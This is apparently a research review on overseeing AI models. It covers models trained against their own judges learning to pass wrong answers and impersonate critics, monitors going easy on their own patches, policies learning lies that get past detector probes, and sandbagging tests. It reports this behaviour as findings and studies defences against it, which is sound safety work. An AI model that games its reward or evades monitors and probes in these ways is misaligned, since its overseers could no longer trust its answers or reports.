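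These judges were marking answers after the fact. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy on a Llama judge's verdicts instead of its own, the gap was 40 points, compared with 61 for self-judging on the same 128 problems. Zhou lists this among the defences that failed, and a 40-point gap is a failure, but it is about a third smaller than the gap from self-judging. Training on the three-judge panel's verdicts raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more of them, going from 56% to 85%, so the policy had apparently learned to write mistakes that would convince judges outside the panel too.

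Panels of stronger models have a milder form of the problem, even when no model is trained against them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the panel of nine by 6.5 points on one language task and 2.5 on another, and roughly tied with it on a third. On the third task, the judges were right 91% of the time when all nine agreed. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one.

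### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem independently didn't stop it from accepting wrong answers. The ordinary prompt already included that instruction, and when Zhou tried a stricter prompt that also told the judge to reject an answer when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and passed the policy's answer only if they matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2%, about one answer in this sample of 128 problems. On the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers from before training, 1.0% of those from after it, and 97% of the right ones.

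This works because a judge that has already committed to its own answer will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The same reasoning can test whether a judge that reports checking the working actually does so. If a judge accepts 71.9% of wrong answers but would get only 7% of the problems wrong alone, it can't be solving them independently of the answer it is shown.

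Wahi's (2026) field report on judging code quality, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, contains a loose parallel. Four rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions achieved nothing. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, although a model had produced most of those reference scores.

Zhou also used the solving judge as the training reward. In three runs it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so the policy had no false acceptances to exploit. This remedy made the reward trustworthy, but the policy's accuracy at maths again stayed flat, at least in such a short training run.

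The result also depends heavily on the policy's handicap. The judge could work through each problem and the policy couldn't, so the same model was right 93% of the time as the judge and about 20% as the policy. The judge is therefore a simple kind of amplified model, with the same weights and more room to think. A developer with such a judge could also distil its answers directly into the policy.

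If the judge and the policy could reason equally well, they would tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose the judge also fails 40% of the problems the policy fails, and repeats the policy's exact mistake on half of those. It would then accept 20% of the policy's wrong answers, even though it had committed to its own answers first. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the guarantee. A separate judge would help if it made different mistakes, which is a better reason to use one than the hope that it will be harder to persuade.

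The judge also has to be able to do the task. On the programming problems with 16 attempts each, committing first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23, but increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. Zhou then used Qwen3-4B, a model a third of the policy's size, to provide the reward, and had it solve each problem before judging the answer. None of the three runs with this reward showed any inflation. But one of them used a random seed for which self-judging hadn't caused inflation either, so only two of the runs tested the remedy.

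The more convincing comparison changed only the marking procedure. Zhou had Qwen3-4B mark the same answers from the two inflated runs in two ways. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, but only 0.5% and 1% when it solved the problems first. In Zhou's experiments, changing the procedure helped far more than changing the model.

A judge that writes its own solutions needn't use much extra computation here. If it writes them without seeing the policy's answers, it needs only one solution per problem, which it can compare with every answer the policy produces.

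### Late collapse

Zhou's policy was unlikely to earn its reward by answering correctly, because it couldn't reason its way to right answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen3-4B base model on the same kind of problems but told it to think step by step. After each solution, they asked the current version of the model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes".

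For a while this worked well. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as with rewards from an answer key. The starting accuracy wasn't much higher than in Zhou's experiment, so low starting accuracy alone doesn't make self-judging fail. It probably matters more whether the model can easily learn to answer correctly.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The model gave an answer of 12 before doing any working, miscalculated the order as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Zhou's limit allows a gap of at most 10 points when a model is right 90% of the time,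 but the limit rises again as soon as accuracy falls.

Separate evaluators didn't prevent this. In an earlier comparison, a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as the live one, but accuracy under frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma evaluators peaked and then declined. When Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the verdicts of the live model and three frozen models from other families, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed.

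Other self-assigned rewards fail in a similar way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned its reward by agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and with enough training it learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with every reward they tried that came from a model's confidence or its majority vote. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model. Models rewarded through self-verification on tasks that are easier to check than to solve kept improving, although He, Zuo and colleagues call that evidence preliminary.

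Rentschler and Roberts stabilised training by putting the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The reward calculation may explain why so few problems with known answers were enough. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives that an answer is correct, and the model learns from differences in reward among its answers to the same problem. Suppose the model has learned to convince the evaluator, which gives one answer a 99% chance of being correct and another 98%. The logarithms differ by only 0.01, so the model learns very little from that problem. If the evaluator has the correct answer, it might give a right answer 99% and a wrong one 1%. The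 logarithms then differ by 4.6, about 450 times as much, so one such problem in a hundred could outweigh all the rest.

This requires some of the model's attempts to be right. The model also shouldn't be able to tell which problems have a known answer. Otherwise, a developer who can verify only the easy problems might end up with a model that is careful on those but careless on the hard ones.

A critic may help where there are no correct answers to supply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports experiments on harder maths with a much larger policy, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separate, weaker, frozen judge. When the policy was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge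 or a critic.

The separate judge held up better when the policy it was judging also learned to criticise its own solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% when rewards came from an answer key. Frozen critics gave no improvement, so it seems the critic had to train alongside the policy. The critic also needed a limit of 150 words or less, because without one it won nearly every debate by writing at length.

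### Beyond answers that can be checked

Zhou's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Rentschler and Roberts's policies had at most about 4 billion. The Gemini results suggest that larger models exploit their judges too, although the judge in that case was weaker than the policy.

It is less clear how to use the remedy outside maths. In maths, a judge can commit to an answer such as 41 and check whether the model's answer matches, but two good plans for defending a network may have almost nothing in common. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on open-ended tasks, even policies trained with reasoning judges got part of their high scores from outputs that also deceived other, stronger judges.

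None of these models had any reason to deceive its judge. Training favoured any answer the judge accepted, including plausible mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest to testing bad intent, by instructing the policy to give wrong answers. The policy soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. A model with a lasting goal of its own would be a harder case. If it also served as the judge, it could commit to the false answer it had given as the policy, so the two answers would match.

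## Agents reviewing their own work

Developers also use AI overseers outside training, to check a finished model's actions before they take effect. On GitHub, where programmers propose changes to code as *pull requests*, AI agents now write many of the proposals and review some of them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests that had both an AI author and an AI reviewer. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269 (a few thousand had both kinds of review). Copilot reviewed nearly all of the AI-reviewed pull requests it wrote, while other products reviewed nearly all of those written by Claude Code. Two products can run on the same model, so a programmer who picks a different product to review the code may still get the model that wrote it.

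### One patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge an action differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. Suppose GPT-5 has to fix a program that crashes on 29 February, and its patch stops the crash but returns the wrong date. The researchers could ask for a rating of this patch in three ways:

- *Same turn:* GPT-5 writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
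- *Previous turn:* the patch appears in the conversation as GPT-5's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- *Fresh context:* a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating.

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own output than when it appears in a user's message.

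The evaluation is *on-policy* if GPT-5 rates the patch it wrote. It is *off-policy* if the researchers insert GPT-5's patch into a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, as though Claude had written it, and ask Claude to rate it. Developers often test monitors off-policy because they can reuse a fixed set of examples.

For the main coding test, Khullar and colleagues chose real software problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve. They used a test suite to determine whether each patch worked, then compared the results with the models' ratings using *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. GPT-5 wrote all the patches in the table.

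| Monitor | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (on-policy) | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 (on-policy) | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 (on-policy) | Same turn | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy) | Previous turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy) | Same turn | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with 11 in 100 in the same turn. The bias mostly raised the ratings of failing patches, which are the ones a monitor has to catch. A developer who tested only off-policy would have seen no problem and might have set an approval threshold that let through far more bad patches than expected.

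The researchers also planted code comments, supposedly from the maintainers, that asked for insecure changes. They kept the patches in which a model had followed these instructions, then asked the same model whether to approve its patch. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after leaking it. Such extreme reversals were rare, but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction.

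Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security of code did not consistently change the bias.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Seven of ten models were on average stricter with essays they hadn't written when those essays were presented as their own. But models underestimated the risk of some computer actions even when they hadn't chosen them. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

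An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a monitor that judges patches by reading them, and real code review is probably harder. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple prompts and didn't test long working sessions. The drop from 0.99 is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how much damage it does in practice.

### What a fresh conversation recovers

Telling a model in a fresh context that it wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings, which is the most useful result for choosing an overseer. Khullar and colleagues described the same insecure patches as the monitor's own work, as another model's, or without naming an author, and a given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. In a post about the paper, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, they add that models in a fresh context were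 hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'.

So the bias comes mostly from the shared conversation, and the developer can avoid much of it without any training by running the same weights in a new conversation. A follow-up question in the old conversation takes a little less compute, because the model can reuse stored results from text it has already processed. But by the rule for estimating compute, a 70-billion-parameter model needs only 7 × 10¹⁵ operations to reread a 50,000-token session. Fine-tuning the fork in the earlier example took as much compute as 60,000 such readings.

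It isn't clear why placement matters so much. Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing something works like a commitment that affects later judgments. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related effect by showing models identical errors either in their own output or in outside text. When errors they could correct in outside text appeared in their own output, models failed to correct 64.5% of them on average. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after an error prompted more corrections, so the models often had the knowledge to fix it.

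Starting a new conversation doesn't guarantee a good review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, planted 150 errors in them, and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The difference between the fresh session and the single review wasn't statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, which disappeared when Song excluded a run whose records couldn't be verified.

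Song's test may understate the benefit, because the model hadn't made the planted errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is weaker when a model reviews others' work. But removing the bias doesn't help a reviewer find errors it isn't able to detect, and the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model review its own work with having another model review it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. In a separate call, a reviewer saw the problem and the draft and returned a final program, without being able to run the code. The table gives the share of programs that passed the tests.

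| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 that had failed and broke 6 that had worked. Claude reviewed the same drafts, fixing 26 and breaking 5. Claude's review was somewhat better but cost about $1.40 for each additional program that passed, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.5's.

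The results for Claude's drafts suggest that a reviewer shouldn't be chosen only because it is a different model. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the drafts and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with a new one that failed. Having Claude write the program with no review was the least expensive way to get 91.4%. The prompt probably contributed to the broken drafts, since it required every reviewer to return a program and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changes. Claude was also the stronger programmer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a better one.

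A fresh conversation also doesn't remove the worry that copies of a misaligned model might deliberately cover for each other.

### Preferring its own answers

Self-attribution bias occurs when a model rates the same text differently depending on where it appears. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over a different one that people consider equally good, and it may persist in a fresh context.

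In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and judge the summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and the other models 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. These results suggested that models prefer their own work because they recognise it.

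But a judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate this from bias, and found that much of capable models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on questions the judge had got wrong.

A judge is also likely to be confused about any model's answers to those questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore added a control. When a judge had given a wrong answer, they measured how much of its vote went to that answer rather than to a correct one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured the vote again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference. Here are some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test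 of general knowledge.

| Judge | Average vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Across all the experiments, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. When the researchers repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own inferior summaries a vote share about 18 to 23 points lower than they gave other models' inferior summaries. The classic result may therefore mostly reflect poor judging. But larger models still showed a substantial bias after the control, and the bias was similar when the researchers compared only answers that made the same mistake. The MMLU figures for the two largest judges come from only 50 to 60 questions each.

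Newer models also seem bad at recognising their own code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) showed five models one program at a time and asked each model whether it had written the program. Accuracy, weighted equally between the model's own programs and other models', was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. When asked to pick their own program from two, most models chose the longer one. GPT-5 picked its own code over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5%. When judging quality, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own programs until the researchers removed comments and standardised the formatting and variable names.

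When an agent approves or rejects its own patch, self-preference is a smaller problem for the developer than self-attribution, because the agent isn't choosing between authors. Self-preference matters more when a judge has to pick the best of several models' work. Standardising the style of that work may then be enough to address it, and costs much less than using another judge.

### Mistakes that different models share

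A judge with no bias towards any author can still approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues measured this kind of similarity with *CAPA*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same figure for two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as the original pair and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models give the right answer average probabilities of 80% and 70% on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 58% of the time. If these two agree 70% of the time, κ is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum.

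Nine judges strongly favored models similar to themselves when they marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to it averaged 0.84. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

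Similarity also affected what a model learned from a separate overseer. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above that of their supervisors. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to their supervisors', even after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two. A separate overseer is therefore more useful if it has learned things that the trained model hasn't.

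Such overseers may be getting harder to find as models become more accurate and their mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues saw this trend among 130 models, even though they compared each one only with other developers' models. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

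How much of this similarity is excessive depends on how similar independent models would be. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier work, including Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg co-wrote, did not account for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the others. Both models are 75% accurate. Based on accuracy alone, one would expect both to be wrong on 6.25% of questions, but the real figure is 12.5%.

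When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI models, their method attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions, and the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

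The same issue affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. High correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that the models reason similarly.

In the example with easy and hard questions, a judge fails on half of the questions that the trained model fails, instead of the quarter that its overall accuracy suggests. This is a problem for oversight whether the cause is similar training or hard questions, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models are too alike, a differently trained judge should help. If the questions are simply hard, the developer needs a better judge or one with more time and help.

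Adding judges helps little when they tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors in panels made up of copies of one model, and found 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By the standard formula for correlated votes, nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges, and nine with a correlation of 0.68 to about 1.4. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent. The mixed panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a panel of equally good independent judges would have been.

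Even a different kind of judge may not help with the most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where a specialised judging model called Jev was confident but disagreed with the reference answer. Three stronger language models all judged 83 of these cases, and their median verdict matched Jev's in 82. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, since four judges rejected them. If the reference answers are right, adding the three models would have corrected only one of Jev's 83 mistakes.

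## Lie detectors, activation classifiers and specialised oversight models

A developer can use a much smaller overseer than a language-model judge, one that reads the trained model's *activations* (the numbers it computes to produce each word) rather than its written output. This overseer draws on the model's own processing without requiring a second large model.

### A probe on one example

FAR.AI built a dataset called DolusChat, in which an AI assistant has awkward information and a user asks about it. In one case, an entertainment app's assistant has a log showing that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children on 1 September. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The honest reply describes the fault, while the deceptive one says that nothing unusual has happened and that use of the app is up 12%.

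A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

z = w · h + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

In Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers at each layer. As an invented example, suppose it had only three, and training had produced the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2, with b = −0.5.

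| Reply | Activations | z | Score for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing unusual has happened" | 2, −1, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| "Yes, there was a fault" | 0.5, 1, 1 | −1.25 | 0.22 |

The developer fits the weights to replies that people have labelled honest or deceptive, then chooses a threshold above which the probe flags a reply. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the lie, while at 0.2 it flags both replies. Lowering the threshold raises the *true positive rate*, the share of lies flagged, but also the *false positive rate*, the share of honest replies flagged.

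The probe works only if the model's activations already differ between lies and honest replies. It uses no information about apps or filters, so in principle it could help with informed oversight, where the model has information that its judge lacks.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a way to use such a probe in training.

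1. Experts label about 5% of the replies as honest or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on them.
2. The probe scores the rest of the replies.
3. Experts review the ones it flags, and cheaper labellers handle the others.
4. The developer trains the policy on the resulting preferences, either directly with DPO or through a reward model with GRPO.

The labellers were simulated, with an undetected lie worth 2 points, an honest reply 1 and a flagged lie −1. Under the formula used for InstructGPT's reward model, a lie had a 73% chance of beating an honest reply if the probe missed it and a 12% chance if the probe flagged it. A policy could therefore do best by telling lies the probe would miss.

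How often the policy lied depended on the probe and the training method. A policy trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its replies when the probe caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the probe caught 57%. A policy trained with DPO lied in 15% of its replies with a probe that caught 82%.

The 93% is surprising because the labels mostly favoured honesty. If the probe catches 57% of lies, the lie should win only about 38% of the comparisons (0.57 × 12% + 0.43 × 73%). But GRPO scores the policy's own replies, so the policy can learn which kinds of lie score well and tell only those. Cundy and Gleave think DPO is safer because it trains on a fixed pair of replies per prompt, which makes it harder for the policy to learn what gets past the probe.

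The penalty for moving away from the reference model also mattered. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, training with a weak penalty produced a policy that told undetected lies in about 90% of its replies, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. A strong penalty works only if the reference model is already honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty, a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, and separate monitors that play no part in the labelling.

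Their probe scored each reply using the activations the original model produced when it processed the reply, rather than the policy's own activations. The overseer was therefore a frozen copy of the original model with a small probe attached. The policy could fool it only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. But the probe also had no access to anything the policy computed but left out of the reply.

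### Larger models and unfamiliar data

A larger model's lies might be easier for the probe to detect, or the model might be better at getting them past it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the GRPO-style experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They kept each policy about equally close to its reference model so that they could compare results across sizes.

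With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. The trend for Qwen was similar but noisier. The trend was less reliable with weaker probes, and there were few runs at 405 billion parameters.

These percentages come from a stricter test than the one used in labelling. For the final measurement, a lie counted as detected only if the probe's score exceeded 0.999. A developer who used a lower threshold would catch some of the lies this test missed, but would also get more false alarms.

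Better probes are only part of the reason for the improvement. With weaker probes, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger models' greater honesty before reinforcement learning outweighed this effect. The result is encouraging for a developer whose large model starts out honest, but it is less informative about a large model that doesn't.

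The main condition is that the probe's training data must resemble the data on which the policy trains. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some probes on MASK, a dataset in which models are under pressure to lie, and others on simple true and false statements, then used them on DolusChat. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of Llama's honest replies, while the MASK probe flagged 3.7% and the one trained on simple statements flagged 14%. For Qwen, the DolusChat probe flagged 1.9% and the MASK probe between 43% and 67%. In a batch of 10,000 honest replies from Qwen, experts would therefore have to review 190 with the DolusChat probe and at least 4,300 with the MASK probe, which defeats the purpose of using cheap labellers.

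A probe can fail even when the subject matter matches its training data. In one test, the probe learned from text by other companies' models, while the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained on its own text. When set to catch a high share of dishonest replies, the probe also flagged more than half of the honest ones. Training the probe on the policy's own text reduced these false alarms.

Once the probe is trained, the developer can also do without the experts by rejecting every flagged reply instead of sending it for review. Undetected deception was about the same as with expert review, roughly 10% to 20% for probes that caught at least 90% of lies. It didn't rise even with a poorly matched probe that wrongly flagged up to half of honest replies. But Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure the effect on the model's general abilities, and rejecting half of the honest replies may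 discard many good ones.

DolusChat is also an easy test for text-based monitors, because every lie contradicts something in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect these monitors to do better than probes on it. They want to test probes on cases where the relevant information is hidden from the text-based monitor, since reading activations should help most there.

### What reading activations costs

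If the policy's own activations are available, a probe adds almost no computation, because the policy has to compute them anyway. A probe with 4,096 weights needs about 8,000 operations to produce a score. A separate judge with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations to read a single token, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter. FAR.AI's method loses much of this saving, because the original model has to process each reply before the probe can score it.

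Anthropic has compared the two kinds of overseer as classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies while people use its Claude models. These classifiers filter a finished model's inputs and outputs rather than train it, so the results are evidence about cost and accuracy, but not about what happens when a model is trained against its detector.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors to recognise requests for dangerous biological information. They compared detectors that reuse the main model's activations with separate classifiers of four sizes, which added 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% to the main model's compute.

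| Detector that reuses activations | Added compute | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all activations | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe on each token, with a running average of its scores | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about whether the request is harmful | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
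| Copy of the main model's final layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% (illustrative) | About the same as the 25% classifier |

Anthropic keeps its largest model's design confidential, so the figures marked "illustrative" are assumptions. The first probe did badly because a short dangerous passage in a long request hardly changes the average. Retraining only the last layer in effect creates a fork that takes very little extra compute and shares every other layer with the model it oversees.

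The figures from production systems are more certain. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system used separate models and added 23.7% to compute. A more accurate version, which judged replies in the context of the conversation, needed about 50% more compute than the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then reduced the compute needed in two steps.

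Anthropic first put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per conversation and screened every conversation, but passed only about 10% on to the large one. It therefore accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, so making the large classifier more efficient would have saved little. Anthropic then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The resulting system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single large classifier and an eighth as much as the two-stage system without probes. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1%. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first system.

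Anthropic kept the separate model. When the probe flags a conversation, a second probe and a separate classifier judge it together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two combined did better than either alone, apparently because they detect different signs of harm. A developer who can run a separate overseer only on suspicious cases therefore still gets most of the benefit of having one.

### A model trained to understand another model

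A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The research lab Transluce proposes training a large, specialised overseer to answer almost any question about a model. In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk on the programme, Steinhardt (2026) argues that AI behaviour is becoming too complex for people to tell reliably whether models are behaving as intended.

The case for specialising is that a general-purpose judge improves only when AI in general improves, and by then the model it oversees has improved too. A developer can get around this by training the overseer on specialised data. Many oversight questions are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check, so the developer can generate huge numbers of examples automatically. The lab had already trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe what individual neurons respond to, and it did this better than GPT-4.

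Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, published in July 2026, describes a plan for an overseer that learns from experiments on one *subject model*. Each experiment is written as a short computer program. One program tests for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse when it thinks it is being evaluated.

1. A language model writes 20 tasks of a particular kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
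2. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label that marks it as a safety evaluation.
3. A judge model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program records whether the unlabelled answers scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, and then the kind of task.
5. The overseer trains to predict the kind of task from the program and the recorded result.

After enough training, the developer can set the result to "true" and have the overseer propose kinds of task on which the subject model probably sandbags. The developer then checks these proposals by running the program on them. This is a great advantage over a judge that only gives a verdict, because nobody has to trust the overseer.

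Transluce argues that this training data can't be wrong, because the results come from running the programs. That is true of what the programs measure, but the program for sandbagging relies on a judge model's ratings. If the judge rates long answers higher, the overseer will learn to find tasks where the label changes the length of the answers. The final check would have the same fault.

The plan calls for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion examples and about a trillion tokens. The largest overseer it mentions has about 100 billion parameters. Training it on everything would take 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 10% of the pretraining compute for the 70-billion-parameter policy in the earlier example. Running the experiments could take more compute than training the overseer. If the subject model were that policy and wrote an average of 10,000 tokens per experiment,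 a billion experiments would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or another 22%. The average is a guess, and experiments that only read activations would need far less compute.

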